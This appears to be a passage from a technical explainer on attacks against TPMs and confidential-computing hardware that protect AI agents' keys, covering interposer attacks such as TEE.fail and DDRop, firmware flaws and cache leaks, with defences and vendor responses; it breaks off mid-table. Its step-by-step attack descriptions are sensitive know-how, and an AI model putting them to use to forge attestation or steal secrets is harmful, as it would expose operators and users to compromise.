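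Infineon released new firmware, but it didn't repair keys that the old firmware had generated. Owners had to replace each key and get services to stop accepting the old one. Similarly, an update that fixes *TPM-FAIL* or EUCLEAK doesn't protect a key that an attacker has already copied.

### Bugs in the shared TPM code

Many manufacturers use the Trusted Computing Group's reference code, so one mistake in it can affect several brands. AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation* describes a 2025 bug, CVE-2025-2884, that could let an ordinary program read data from the TPM's memory or disrupt the TPM.

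In August 2026 the group disclosed two more bugs; exploiting either one requires administrator access to the machine. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) explains CVE-2026-6726, in which the TPM fails to clear a memory slot before reusing it. Malware can exploit this to make the TPM attest that a key the malware created in software is hardware-bound. The certifier then issues a certificate for the key, and the attacker can copy the key anywhere and use it to sign false quotes. The agent's existing keys remain in the TPM.

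CVE-2026-6727 is a timing leak in RSA decryption. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) warns that an attacker can use it to decrypt data sent to the endorsement key, including the certifier's challenge. The attacker can then answer the challenge on behalf of a software key.

On August 12, CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) listed AMD and Intel as affected by both bugs. The status of most other companies, including Infineon, Microsoft and the largest cloud providers, was unknown. The maintainer of libtpms, a software library for virtual TPMs, said normal builds weren't affected. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists fixes that AMD sent to computer makers between May and August, but owners have to wait for their computer's maker to release them. Intel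 (2026) also released updates for CVE-2026-6726.

Certifiers can protect themselves before every machine has the update. In the newer exchange, the certifier sends the TPM a temporary key, and the TPM's statement contains two identifiers for the key it attests to. The identifiers match only if that attested key is outside the TPM, so the certifier can reject any statement in which they match. However, the timing leak could expose the temporary key if the certifier encrypts it to an RSA endorsement key. Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) therefore recommends moving to elliptic-curve endorsement keys.

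If a certifier must keep using RSA, it can set a deadline. The attack needs about one decryption attempt for each bit. If each attempt takes 100 milliseconds, a 100-second deadline allows 1,000 attempts, fewer than half of the 2,048 needed. After an update, the certifier should revoke the old attestation keys and certify new ones. It should also keep checking the firmware version, because some TPMs may let an attacker reinstall the old firmware.

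### What each defence leaves open

| Attack | Encrypted session | PIN as well as PCRs | Firmware update | New key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the wires | Stops it | Stops a thief who doesn't know the PIN | No help | No help |
| Reset and replay | No help | Stops a thief who doesn't know the PIN | Can stop resets by software | No help |
| *faulTPM* | No help | Only a strong one, if the software also encrypts with it | No help | Only on other hardware |
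| Resetting the PIN count | No help | Only a long one | Possible for AMD's flaw | No help |
| *TPM-FAIL* and EUCLEAK | No help | Can stop a thief from requesting signatures | Stops the leak | Needed if someone may have copied the old one |
| ROCA | No help | No help | Stops new weak keys | Needed |
| The 2026 bugs | No help | No help | Fixes them | Needed for attestation keys |

A PIN is the most useful defence if a laptop is stolen, but someone has to type it. If the owner enters it each morning, the agent can then start on its own. When an agent must resume after an overnight update, nobody is there to enter the PIN, so the TPM has to release its secrets based on the PCR values alone. Saving the PIN in an unencrypted startup script would let a thief read it. Jacob and colleagues describe the same problem for servers, where every restart for a security update would need someone to enter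 the PIN.

Both *faulTPM* and *Not Discrete Enough* judge a firmware TPM harder to attack than a separate chip on a machine that starts unattended. For private keys and short PINs, *faulTPM* prefers separate chips, because its researchers knew of no attack that had extracted a separate chip's entire state. But *Not Discrete Enough*, which shares two authors with *faulTPM*, makes a general recommendation to build the TPM into the processor.

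The owner can also give the agent a signing key that never leaves the TPM instead of a sealed password. A thief who resets a separate TPM chip could still sign with the key, but only while holding the laptop, and services can revoke the key once the owner reports the theft. A remote key service could also refuse to send the agent's secrets after a report. Until then, the service would accept the forged boot record, so a laptop stolen on Friday evening might keep signing in as the agent until someone noticed on Monday that it was gone.

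## Attacks on server memory with physical access

A server TEE keeps an agent's login key and conversations in ordinary memory modules, which plug into slots on the motherboard. The processor encrypts everything it writes there, so someone who taps the wires sees only ciphertext, the scrambled form of the data. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers published five attacks that steal secrets or forge attestation evidence without breaking the encryption. The attacks exploit two gaps: equal data at the same address always gives equal ciphertext, and the processor doesn't check that what it reads is the latest version.

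### Recognising values and restoring old ones

Intel's servers encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks with a method called AES-XTS:

**C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T**

P is the data, C is the ciphertext, E is encryption with a secret key, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and T is a number that the processor calculates from the memory address. The same data therefore gives different ciphertext at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so writing the same data to the same address again gives the same ciphertext. This is called deterministic encryption, and AMD's memory encryption is also deterministic.

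Suppose an agent's virtual machine has a setting, always at the same address, that controls whether the agent may publish software without asking:

| Step | Setting | Ciphertext in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent starts | Ask first | 3F A1 … |
| 2. A person approves one release | Allowed | C8 07 … |
| 3. The release ends | Ask first | 3F A1 … |

Someone watching the wires can see at step 3 that the setting has returned to its first value. If a new release appeared on a public site during step 2, they can also work out that C8 07 stands for "Allowed" and recognise it from then on.

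An attacker who can also write to the memory could save C8 07 at step 2 and put it back after step 3. The processor would decrypt it without error, and the agent would publish without asking. This is a replay attack, and protection against it is called freshness.

Recognising values is enough to steal an ECDSA signing key, because it can reveal the secret random number k, and the private key can be computed from k and the signature. Fast signing code often prepares a table of intermediate results, then reads k a few bits at a time and fetches the matching entry. If it reads four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit k needs 64 fetches. The attacker builds a dictionary of the ciphertexts that the 16 entries produce, observes which one appears at each fetch, and so recovers k four bits at a time.

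Programmers already write signing code that takes the same time for every key, to prevent timing attacks like *TPM-FAIL*. That doesn't help here, because the attacker compares values, not timings.

### Why servers gave up freshness

The first version of SGX had neither gap. Gueron (2016) describes its memory encryption, which set the security boundary at the processor package and treated all memory outside it as untrusted. One stated goal was that data written at different times, even to the same address, should look random to an observer.

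The processor kept a counter for each block of memory and increased it at every write. It used the counter in the encryption, so the same data produced new ciphertext each time it was written. It also used the counter to compute an integrity value, a short keyed checksum stored with the block. If an attacker restored an old block, the processor would detect it because the old checksum no longer matched the current counter.

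The counters were in memory too, so an attacker might have restored an old counter along with the old block. A second layer of counters therefore protected the first, a third protected the second, and so on up to a root inside the processor that nobody outside could change. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree or an integrity tree.

The integrity tree limited how much memory SGX could protect because, according to an Intel support page, it took up space on the processor and was hard to expand. Earlier servers offered 256 MB for enclaves, far too little for a database or a language model. Intel dropped the tree in its third-generation Xeon Scalable processors and switched to AES-XTS, which raised the limit to 512 GB per processor. Without the tree, SGX can't detect when an attacker replaces encrypted memory with an older copy. The memory encryption in TDX and SEV-SNP, which protect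 whole virtual machines, has the same weakness.

Developers knew about the risk at the time. According to a draft of Linux's SGX documentation, which Dr. Greg (2020) quotes in the mailing-list thread *docs*, the newer processors lose integrity and replay protection, but an attacker would need an interposer to exploit this. For several years, people widely assumed that an interposer would be expensive.

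### From BadRAM to WireTap

In some of the five attacks, the attacker only watches the memory traffic, and in the others the attacker also interferes with it. Current servers use DDR5 memory, the successor to DDR4.

| Attack | Memory | Watches or interferes | Reported cost and time | Affected products | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | DDR4 and DDR5 | Interferes | Under $10 | SEV-SNP | False attestation reports and backdoors in virtual machines |
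| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Interferes | About $50 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Access to enclave memory and false SEV-SNP attestation |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Watches | About $1,000; 45 minutes | SGX | An attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Watches | Under $1,000; three minutes | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys and a signing key from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Interferes | $159 in parts; minutes to install | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | A victim's memory and a forged measurement, both on TDX |

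The BadRAM attack needs no interposer. Each memory module has a small chip that stores its size, which the processor reads at startup. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* describes how the researchers altered this chip to make a module appear larger than it was. The extra addresses had no memory of their own, so they led to cells that already had an address.

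SEV-SNP stops the hypervisor from writing to a virtual machine's memory through its proper address, but the hypervisor could still write through a second address for the same memory. The attacker couldn't decrypt the contents, but could copy old ciphertext and put it back, which was enough to fake an attestation report and hide a backdoor in a protected virtual machine. Intel and AMD responded with firmware that looks for duplicate addresses at startup.

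Battering RAM gets past that check because its interposer passes memory traffic through unchanged while the server starts. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker then flips a switch, and the device begins to redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The device costs $50, according to the abstract of the researchers' conference talk, reproduced on the cysecstream (2026) blog.

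The damage was worse on SGX than on SEV-SNP. SGX servers encrypt all enclaves with a single key, so an attacker can save a victim's ciphertext and put it back once the same address belongs to the attacker's own enclave, which then reads it as plaintext. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, describes the result as arbitrary read and write access to enclave memory. AMD gives each virtual machine its own key, and on SEV-SNP the researchers falsified the attestation instead.

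WireTap observes memory traffic on DDR4 servers without altering it, and uses the dictionary method to recover the key that signs SGX quotes. Particle.news' *WireTap Attack Steals Intel SGX Attestation Keys via DDR4 Interposer* reports that this took about 45 minutes. Anyone with that key can produce SGX evidence for software that never ran in an enclave. Several blockchain networks let strangers join by presenting such evidence, and an attacker with the key could have read those networks' private data.

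Owners of newer servers could still hope that DDR5, which runs faster, was out of reach. TEE.fail showed in October 2025 that it wasn't.

### TEE.fail

Earlier research had put the cost of watching memory traffic at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) watched DDR5 traffic for less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment and a hobbyist's skills. They attacked servers with fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected too.

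The device monitors only one of a server's memory channels, and an Intel server needs at least 16 of them to run TDX. The attacker therefore also has to control the operating system, which determines where data goes in memory, and use it to place the target data on the monitored channel. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes once everything is in place.

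On Intel, the researchers extracted the PCK, the key that certifies a platform's attestation key, from an "UpToDate" machine. A small Intel enclave holds the PCK, and its memory uses the same deterministic encryption as the rest of the machine's memory. Once they had the PCK, they could create and certify their own attestation key and use it to sign any measurements they liked on an ordinary computer, without needing the interposer or the server again.

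Forged evidence from a TDX virtual machine can also defeat attestation of Nvidia GPUs, without any attack on the GPUs themselves. Chuang and colleagues tested dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX virtual machines, including ones that use a GPU. They took genuine evidence from a confidential GPU in a different computer and presented it as coming from their own. Measured software in the virtual machine would normally catch this, but they had forged the evidence that this software was running.

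Two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation this way while running without TEE protection. The chat interface's operator could have read every conversation while users saw apparent proof that the model was running on a protected GPU. An agent that checks a model provider's evidence before sending the provider a company's source code could be deceived in the same way.

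Protecting the attestation keys better wouldn't have been enough to secure the data in enclaves. In another test, the researchers recovered an application's private key from an enclave without attacking those keys. The application was Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all share one master key. The private key gave the researchers the master key and, with it, the network's confidential data.

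Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of AMD's Zen 5 processors, stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext. AMD added it after attacks that worked purely in software, and it blocks those attacks, but the ciphertext still crosses the wires to the memory module. Chuang and colleagues read it there and extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside a confidential virtual machine. An agent that signs its logins with OpenSSL in such a machine would risk losing its key in the same way.

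### DDRop

TEE.fail can read secrets, but it can't change what a virtual machine does. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented an interposer that makes a DDR5 memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it. The old data remains, and the processor later reads it as if it were new.

The parts for the DDR5 interposer cost $159 per device when the researchers built ten. That figure excludes assembly and design research, but the team has published the design, so others can skip most of that research. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. This one runs at full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes. The attacker also needs control of the hypervisor and the server's firmware, after which the rest of the attack happens in software.

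The most serious results are on Intel TDX. Every virtual machine has page tables, which list the physical memory that each of its addresses refers to. TDX keeps these tables in encrypted memory and lets only the TDX Module edit them. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker starts a confidential virtual machine of their own.
2. They prepare old ciphertext in a part of memory that will become one of its page tables.
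3. The TDX Module writes empty entries there to clear it, and the interposer drops the write.
4. The old ciphertext decrypts into page-table entries that the attacker chose.

The attacker's machine can now reach any physical address in the server. This needs no bug in the victim's software, and De Meulemeester and colleagues report that it works every time.

The attacker's options now depend on how TDX checks memory. The default mode, called logical integrity, has no cryptographic checksum to detect changes made under another machine's key. In this mode, the researchers overwrote the settings of a victim's virtual machine, including the one that turns on debugging. The victim's settings are encrypted with a different key, so the attacker can't choose the decrypted values, but each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debugging on. The chance that ten attempts all fail is about one in a thousand.

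With debugging on, the researchers copied the victim's memory in plaintext and then restored the original settings. The victim kept running, and any evidence it produced afterwards showed that debugging was off. An agent could therefore pass an honest check and receive its database password, which the host could later copy from memory.

TDX also has a stronger mode called cryptographic integrity. In this mode, the processor stores a 28-bit integrity value with each cache line, the 64-byte unit in which processors usually read memory (Intel, 2026). If a different machine's key produced the data, the value will almost certainly be wrong, because a random value would pass only about once in 268 million tries. This check stops the attack on the victim's debug setting.

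This defense doesn't stop attackers from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine, because all the data involved is encrypted with the right key. The attacker starts a virtual machine with a backdoor and uses the altered page tables to overwrite its launch measurement, MRTD, with the value for approved software. When the virtual machine requests attestation, the TDX Module returns a valid report containing the false measurement.

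A verifier is unlikely to detect the rogue machine, because the nonce is fresh, the signature is genuine, and the processor can be fully patched. The run-time registers don't help either, because software inside the machine can extend them with the approved hashes and supply a log that replays correctly. If a key service releases an agent's password to the machine, the attacker gets the password.

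Unlike TEE.fail, this forgery doesn't give the attacker a key to use elsewhere, so the rogue machine has to run on the server with the interposer. A verifier that accepts only servers from a known data centre would therefore reject a tampered server anywhere else, but it would still accept one that an insider had tampered with inside that data centre.

*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that DDRop was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. It also works against SGX and SEV-SNP, but De Meulemeester and colleagues forged attestation only on TDX.

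### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD don't treat these attacks as flaws in their products. In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) wrote that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against someone with physical access. It cited its 2021 paper, *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, as the original statement of these limits. Intel didn't plan to issue a CVE, the standard identifier for a security flaw. It recommended the cryptographic integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM, and told customers to assess the physical security of the platforms they rely on. Intel kept the same position after TEE.fail.

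AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the researchers' attack worked and announces that AMD plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model (the list of attackers a product is meant to withstand). AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, about attacks that redirect addresses, gives the same reason.

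The researchers answer that customers buy confidential computing to protect data from the cloud provider, whose staff can open the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list threats including rogue technicians and contractors, tampering with memory modules during delivery, and government-compelled access. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, also names maintenance staff and large-scale state surveillance as threats, and says the attack leaves no trace.

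Chuang and colleagues argue that many applications, especially blockchain networks, use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator, and let anyone with valid evidence join from anywhere. An attacker in these networks owns the server and can work on it for weeks. The equipment costs less than $1,000, so it is hard to keep dismissing physical attacks as expensive laboratory work, as the people behind some of these networks had done.

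The makers published the limits, so customers who read the technical papers had fair warning. But the original SGX was designed to withstand an attacker who controlled the memory, and the makers kept much of the same promise about untrusted operators for newer products that lacked this protection. A customer who hears that a TEE keeps data private "even from the cloud provider" would reasonably expect it to protect against a technician with a $159 device.

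Processor makers have sometimes fixed attacks that they call out of scope. They added startup checks after BadRAM. As an extra layer of defence, AMD released fixes in December 2025 for another physical attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, although it considered that attack outside the threat model too. Whether makers fix such an attack probably depends on how practical the fix is. AMD could fix that one in firmware, but the way a processor encrypts memory is part of its circuitry.

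There is still a good case for relying on the data centre to prevent interposer attacks, because they all need someone to open the server and someone to control its software. A large cloud provider can give those jobs to different people, record who enters each room and move customers off a server before anyone works on it. A technician may not know which of thousands of servers is running a particular agent. A TEE in such a data centre also still offers real protection against an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor remotely.

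That case is weaker against DDRop than against TEE.fail, because DDRop needs only one short visit and the software part can come months later. An attacker who tampers with the hardware before delivery doesn't have to get past the guards. The data centre's security also can't protect a customer from the company that runs it, or from a court order that the company has to obey.

For an agent's owner, it matters most who the host is. If the verifier also checks who owns the platform, using a TEE at a large cloud provider means that only a few people working together could read the agent's memory, rather than anyone with administrator access. On a cheap AI marketplace where the host owns the hardware, the same attestation evidence offers little protection against that host.

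### What new hardware would have to add

Closing both gaps requires two protections that the first SGX had, but for a thousand times as much memory. Ciphertext has to change at every write, which would defeat the dictionaries that WireTap and TEE.fail use. The processor also has to detect old data, which would stop BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop from replaying it.

Integrity values alone aren't enough to detect stale data, as DDRop showed on TDX. An old block still matches its old integrity value, so it passes the check. Counters kept in memory without an integrity tree above them aren't enough either, because an attacker who can interfere with memory can restore the old counter along with the old block.

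A rough calculation shows the cost of a full tree. Suppose every 64-byte line has an 8-byte counter:

- 512 GB of memory contains about 8.6 billion lines, so their counters take up 64 GB.
- Eight counters fit in one line, so the next layer needs 8 GB to protect them, the one after that 1 GB, and so on.
- The tree has 11 layers before it reaches a single root in the processor.

Reading one line could then require reading and checking up to 11 others. The processor can avoid most of these reads by caching recently used counters, but this works less well for programs that jump around a large amount of memory.

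Researchers have proposed designs with less overhead. *SecScale* (2024) lets the processor use data before it finishes checking it, and replaces the single tree of counters with many smaller structures. *SecDDR* (2022) protects the connection between the processor and the memory, where an interposer sits. It avoids the large tree but requires changes to the memory chips, so processor makers would need memory makers' cooperation to introduce it.

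None of this will help servers already in use, since a microcode update can't change their memory encryption. A company that bought TDX servers this year will have the same two gaps until it replaces them.

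## Attacks through firmware and processor flaws

Unlike interposer attacks, which require someone to open the server, attacks on many firmware and processor flaws need only software, so a data centre's physical security doesn't stop them. For a verifier, these flaws differ mainly in how they affect the evidence. Some let an attacker run unrecorded code, which leaves the quote accurate but incomplete. Others let an attacker corrupt the component that measures the software or signs the result, so the quote can be false. A third kind leaks the agent's secrets while the quote remains complete and accurate.

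### BlackLotus, LogoFAIL and PKfail

BlackLotus is malware for Windows PCs that starts before the operating system and can switch off BitLocker and antivirus software. The security firm ESET analysed it in March 2023 and found that it bypassed secure boot on fully updated Windows 11 machines by installing an old Microsoft boot loader with a known flaw. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022 but hadn't banned the old loader, so PCs still accepted its signature.

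PCR 4 would have shown the old loader. PCR 7 could look normal during the boot in which BlackLotus exploited the flaw, because the old and repaired loaders were signed with the same certificate. The attacker might then have obtained an agent's password if it was sealed only to PCR 7. On later boots, BlackLotus started through shim, the Linux loader, which is signed with a different certificate that would stand out in a Windows machine's PCR 7 log.

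Microsoft began banning the old loaders in stages in May 2023, because an immediate ban would have stopped older recovery disks from starting. A verifier can check whether a particular machine has the ban by reading the ban list in the PCR 7 log.

LogoFAIL is harder to detect. Many PCs show the maker's logo when they start, and the security firm Binarly reported in December 2023 that an attacker could use a malformed logo to run code inside the firmware. The flaws were in image-reading code from the three main firmware suppliers, AMI, Insyde and Phoenix. Secure boot doesn't check the logo because the firmware treats it as data rather than a program. If the firmware reads the logo from the disk's boot partition, it typically doesn't measure the logo either.

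The attacker's code then runs inside genuine firmware that the machine has already measured. It can alter the boot loader in memory after the firmware has hashed it, so every PCR can still hold an approved value. A service would receive a quote that passes its checks even while malware on the laptop was using the agent's login key.

Bootkitty, a Linux bootkit that came from a student project in 2024, exploited LogoFAIL without hiding from measured boot. It used a malicious logo to add its own key to shim's list of accepted keys. That key would appear in PCR 14 and the bootkit's loader in PCR 4. Computer makers began releasing firmware fixes for LogoFAIL in December 2023, and a verifier can use PCR 0 to require patched firmware.

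PKfail was a mistake in key management. In July 2024, Binarly found that hundreds of device models had shipped with a test key from AMI as their Platform Key, which controls all the other secure boot keys. The test key's certificate included the words "DO NOT TRUST", and the private half of the key had leaked. Anyone who had the private half could authorise a new signing key and use it to sign malware that secure boot would accept.

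PCR 7 would record the attacker's new key, and PCR 4 would record the malware. But AMI's test key was measured into PCR 7 from the first boot, so a verifier that copied its reference values from an uncompromised machine of the same model would accept it. To detect the test key, the verifier has to look for it in the event log. A firmware update that replaces the test key fixes the problem.

### Diverting a virtual machine after launch

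BadAML showed that a host can change a confidential virtual machine from inside after the launch measurement. StackWarp, disclosed in January 2026, uses a processor flaw to similar effect. Programs store temporary data and return addresses in an area of memory called the stack, and the stack pointer register holds the current position in it. A malicious host can shift this pointer while the virtual machine is running, so the approved program continues in the wrong place or with the wrong data.

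According to OODA Loop's *New ‘StackWarp’ Attack Threatens Confidential VMs on AMD Processors*, researchers used the attack to recover RSA keys, get past the password checks of OpenSSH and sudo, and run code in the guest's kernel. The attack would not have changed the launch digest. The flaw affects AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors. AMD rated it as low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for its EPYC server processors had been available since July 2025. The low rating is hard to reconcile with those results for a customer who bought SEV-SNP because they don't trust the host.

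### AMD's microcode signatures

Microcode is low-level code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions. AMD can change it with signed updates. In February 2025, researchers at Google disclosed CVE-2024-56161, a flaw in how the processor checks the signature.

A microcode update includes a public key, and the processor checks that a short digest of this key matches that of AMD's real key. The check is safe only if nobody can make another key with the same digest. AMD computed the digests with AES-CMAC, a keyed checksum that prevents this only if attackers don't know its secret key. Every processor since Zen 1 contained the same secret key, an example printed in a US government standard. The researchers could therefore make their own signing key with the right digest and sign any microcode they liked.

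The attack needs administrator rights on the host, which a cloud operator has. To demonstrate it, the researchers changed the processor's random-number instruction to always return 4. An agent that relied only on this instruction to create its login key would get a key the host could predict. The launch digest would still be correct, because AMD's separate security processor calculates it, but the main processor would no longer run the measured code faithfully.

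The flaw affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. A new microcode update alone wouldn't have been enough, because a processor loses its updates when it powers off and starts again with the weak check. AMD also changed the security processor's firmware so that the repaired check is in place before the main processor can load any other microcode. SEV-SNP evidence includes the microcode version, so a verifier can require the fix.

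### The table that keeps the host out

SEV-SNP depends on the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which lists who owns each page of memory. The processor consults it before it lets the hypervisor write to a page. Schlueter (2025), in *RMPocalypse*, shows sample entries like these:

| Physical page | Can the hypervisor write to it? | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| 0x0000 | No | Virtual machine 5 |
| 0x1000 | Yes | None |
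| 0x3000 | No | Virtual machine 7 |

The RMP is in ordinary memory, so it includes entries for its own pages, which stop the hypervisor from editing the table. When the server starts, though, the table is empty, so something else has to stop the hypervisor from writing to it while the security processor fills it in. *RMPocalypse* (2025) exploited this period to break SEV-SNP on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, all the generations that supported it.

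Later attacks developed at ETH Zurich reached the security processor through the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD chip. The fabric's routing rules determine, for each address, whether an access goes to main memory or to a device. The server's UEFI firmware sets up many of these rules, and SEV-SNP's design treats that firmware as untrusted.

*Fabricked* (2026) found that rules for devices take precedence over rules for main memory. If a malicious host adds a device rule that covers the RMP's addresses, the security processor's writes go to the wrong place even though the rules for main memory are correct, and the RMP never gets its proper contents. The researchers used this to forge attestation reports and turn on debugging for a victim's virtual machine, and none of SEV-SNP's checks detected the attack.

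*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, from Tom's Hardware, dates the disclosure to April. Fixes for some processors already existed by then. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* says the flaw affects some Zen 5 products, but it also lists updates for the older EPYC 7003 and 8004 series, dated December 2 and December 15, 2025.

BreakFAST attacks the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory a device can access, and works without damaging the RMP. The hypervisor isn't allowed to change the IOMMU's SEV-SNP settings, but the security processor is. The hypervisor can misroute one of the security processor's ordinary writes to change the fabric's own controls, then misroute another to switch off the IOMMU's protection. Any device under the host's control can then read and change the agent's memory.

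According to *BreakFAST* (2026), the attack worked every time on Zen 4 and Zen 5 and took 1 to 25 milliseconds. The project's summary attributes the attack to two design decisions: the security processor uses its special privileges even for memory accesses that don't need them, and the hypervisor can change where those accesses go.

Staleus misconfigures another part of the fabric, a bridge called SYSHUB. A processor often holds the newest version of some data in its cache before writing it to main memory. Staleus makes the security processor read the old version from main memory. Like DDRop, this leaves a processor working with old data, but Staleus needs no interposer. According to *Staleus*, Intel TDX and Arm CCA are immune to this attack because they don't rely on a separate security processor as their root of trust.

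Intel disclosed critical flaws in its TDX software in November 2026. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that some of the fixes Intel and AMD announced that month were still pending.

### Mior

Mior, which became public in November 2026, also corrupts the RMP while SEV-SNP is starting. The ETH Zurich researchers believe that the security processor reads back what it has written to check it, so they sent its accesses to a device that could return the right values. They used a graphics card, which has memory of its own. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes how the attack works:

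1. The attacker controls the server's UEFI firmware and leaves the memory-routing settings unlocked.
2. The attacker changes the routing so that some of the security processor's accesses go to the graphics card instead of main memory.
3. The security processor writes the RMP and reads it back. The card returns the expected values, so the checks pass and start-up finishes without errors.
4. Part of the real RMP in main memory is still uninitialised, including the entry that should protect the table itself.
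5. The hypervisor can now rewrite the table's protections.

In one test, the researchers turned on debugging for a confidential virtual machine whose owner had disabled it. They could then read and write the machine's memory with the security processor's debug commands. This worked in all 1,000 attempts.

In another test, they copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one. The security processor then signed reports that described the harmless machine. As with DDRop, an attacker could use such a report to obtain the agent's database password from a key service, but would not get a key to use on another server.

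*Mior* (2026) calls the attack software-only because nobody has to tamper with the processor or memory. The attacker still needs control of the hypervisor, the UEFI firmware and a suitable device, such as a graphics card, which servers that run AI models often have already. A rogue provider controls all three, but an intruder who has taken over only the hypervisor would also need control of the firmware.

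AMD can't treat Mior as out of scope, as it does interposer attacks, because SEV-SNP is meant to protect a virtual machine even when the host's firmware is malicious. The researchers demonstrated the attack on one Zen 5 processor, an EPYC 9135, and turning on Ciphertext Hiding didn't stop it. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected but couldn't modify the firmware of such machines to test them.

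According to The Hacker News, AMD lists a security-processor firmware fix dated August 12, 2026, and planned to send the platform firmware to server makers in December. Customers then have to wait for their server maker's update. The fix for Fabricked doesn't stop Mior, so customers have to check AMD's notices for each attack separately. AMD has repaired several faults one at a time, but the security processor still shares a routing network with untrusted software, so more attacks of this kind seem likely.

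### SKYFALL and other leaks

SKYFALL, from a team at ETH Zurich and Google, reads leftover data from a processor's cache. The cache keeps recently used data in slots. To save time, an AMD processor uses a short hash of the address, called a µtag, to predict which slot to read, and checks the full address afterwards. Two addresses can share a µtag, so the processor may briefly work with data from the wrong slot. It discards the result, but an attacker can still infer the data from small differences in timing.

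AMD disclosed leaks of this type, called Transient Scheduler Attacks, in July 2025 and responded by clearing leftover data at certain points. At the time, researchers thought that the processor calculated µtags only from virtual addresses, the ones ordinary programs use. *SKYFALL* shows that it also calculates them from physical and internal addresses, which it uses for more sensitive data.

The researchers also found a case that AMD's clean-up missed. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, the processor has already loaded part of the machine's saved state into the cache and leaves it there, where the hypervisor can read it.

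The team used this to recover the contents of a virtual machine's registers and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they changed the test machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. According to The Hacker News, they believe a real attacker could instead step through the virtual machine's instructions until the key appeared. An agent's signing key could be at risk in the same way whenever software in the virtual machine uses it.

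SKYFALL also exposed decrypted microcode updates and memory reserved for System Management Mode, a firmware mode with more privileges than the operating system. AMD assigned SKYFALL the identifier CVE-2026-40671. The researchers demonstrated the attack on EPYC server processors, for which AMD lists a microcode fix dated August 12, 2026. AMD planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in November.

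An attacker may not need a key to learn what an agent is doing. TDXRay, a 2026 attack by researchers at UC San Diego, CISPA and Google, reconstructed users' prompts word for word from a language model running in a TDX virtual machine. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer looks up each piece of it in a large table. The host can see which 64-byte parts of memory the tokenizer accesses and match them to words, even though the table's contents are encrypted.

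The attack exploits how the software accesses memory, so the measurements remain correct, and even the latest processor firmware may not prevent it. A tokenizer that accessed the same memory regardless of the text would prevent this leak but run more slowly.

### Intel's fuse keys

The keys that protect SGX and Intel's firmware TPM derive from secrets that Intel permanently burns into fuses in each chip during manufacturing. Researchers at the security company Positive Technologies have extracted several of these secrets from Intel's low-power Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake chips. Their work involves two separate groups of keys, and reports about them are easy to confuse.

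One group of flaws affects the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME), a small controller whose jobs include running Intel's firmware TPM. Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* explains that each chip has its own CSME fuse secrets, encrypted with a Fuse Encryption Key that all chips of the same generation share. The researchers had already found ways to read the encrypted secrets. They then extracted and published the shared key for each of two chip generations.

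They could do this because CSME firmware can overwrite the key inside an encryption circuit one byte at a time. An attacker replaces one byte with a guess and encrypts some known data. If the result hasn't changed, the guess was right. A 16-byte key then takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, instead of up to 2¹²⁸.

The other group concerns SGX. Lauverjat explains in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw* that each processor has a Fuse Key0 for attestation and a Fuse Key1 for sealing. A Global Wrapping Key, built into the circuitry of every chip made to the same design, encrypts both.

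In August 2024, Mark Ermolov of Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted the two fuse keys from a Gemini Lake chip, in encrypted form only. Lauverjat judged the encrypted keys unusable but warned that an attacker who also obtained the wrapping key could forge SGX evidence. On March 31, 2026, Ermolov announced that he had extracted the wrapping key.

| Key | Chips that share it | What the researchers obtained |
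|---|---|---|
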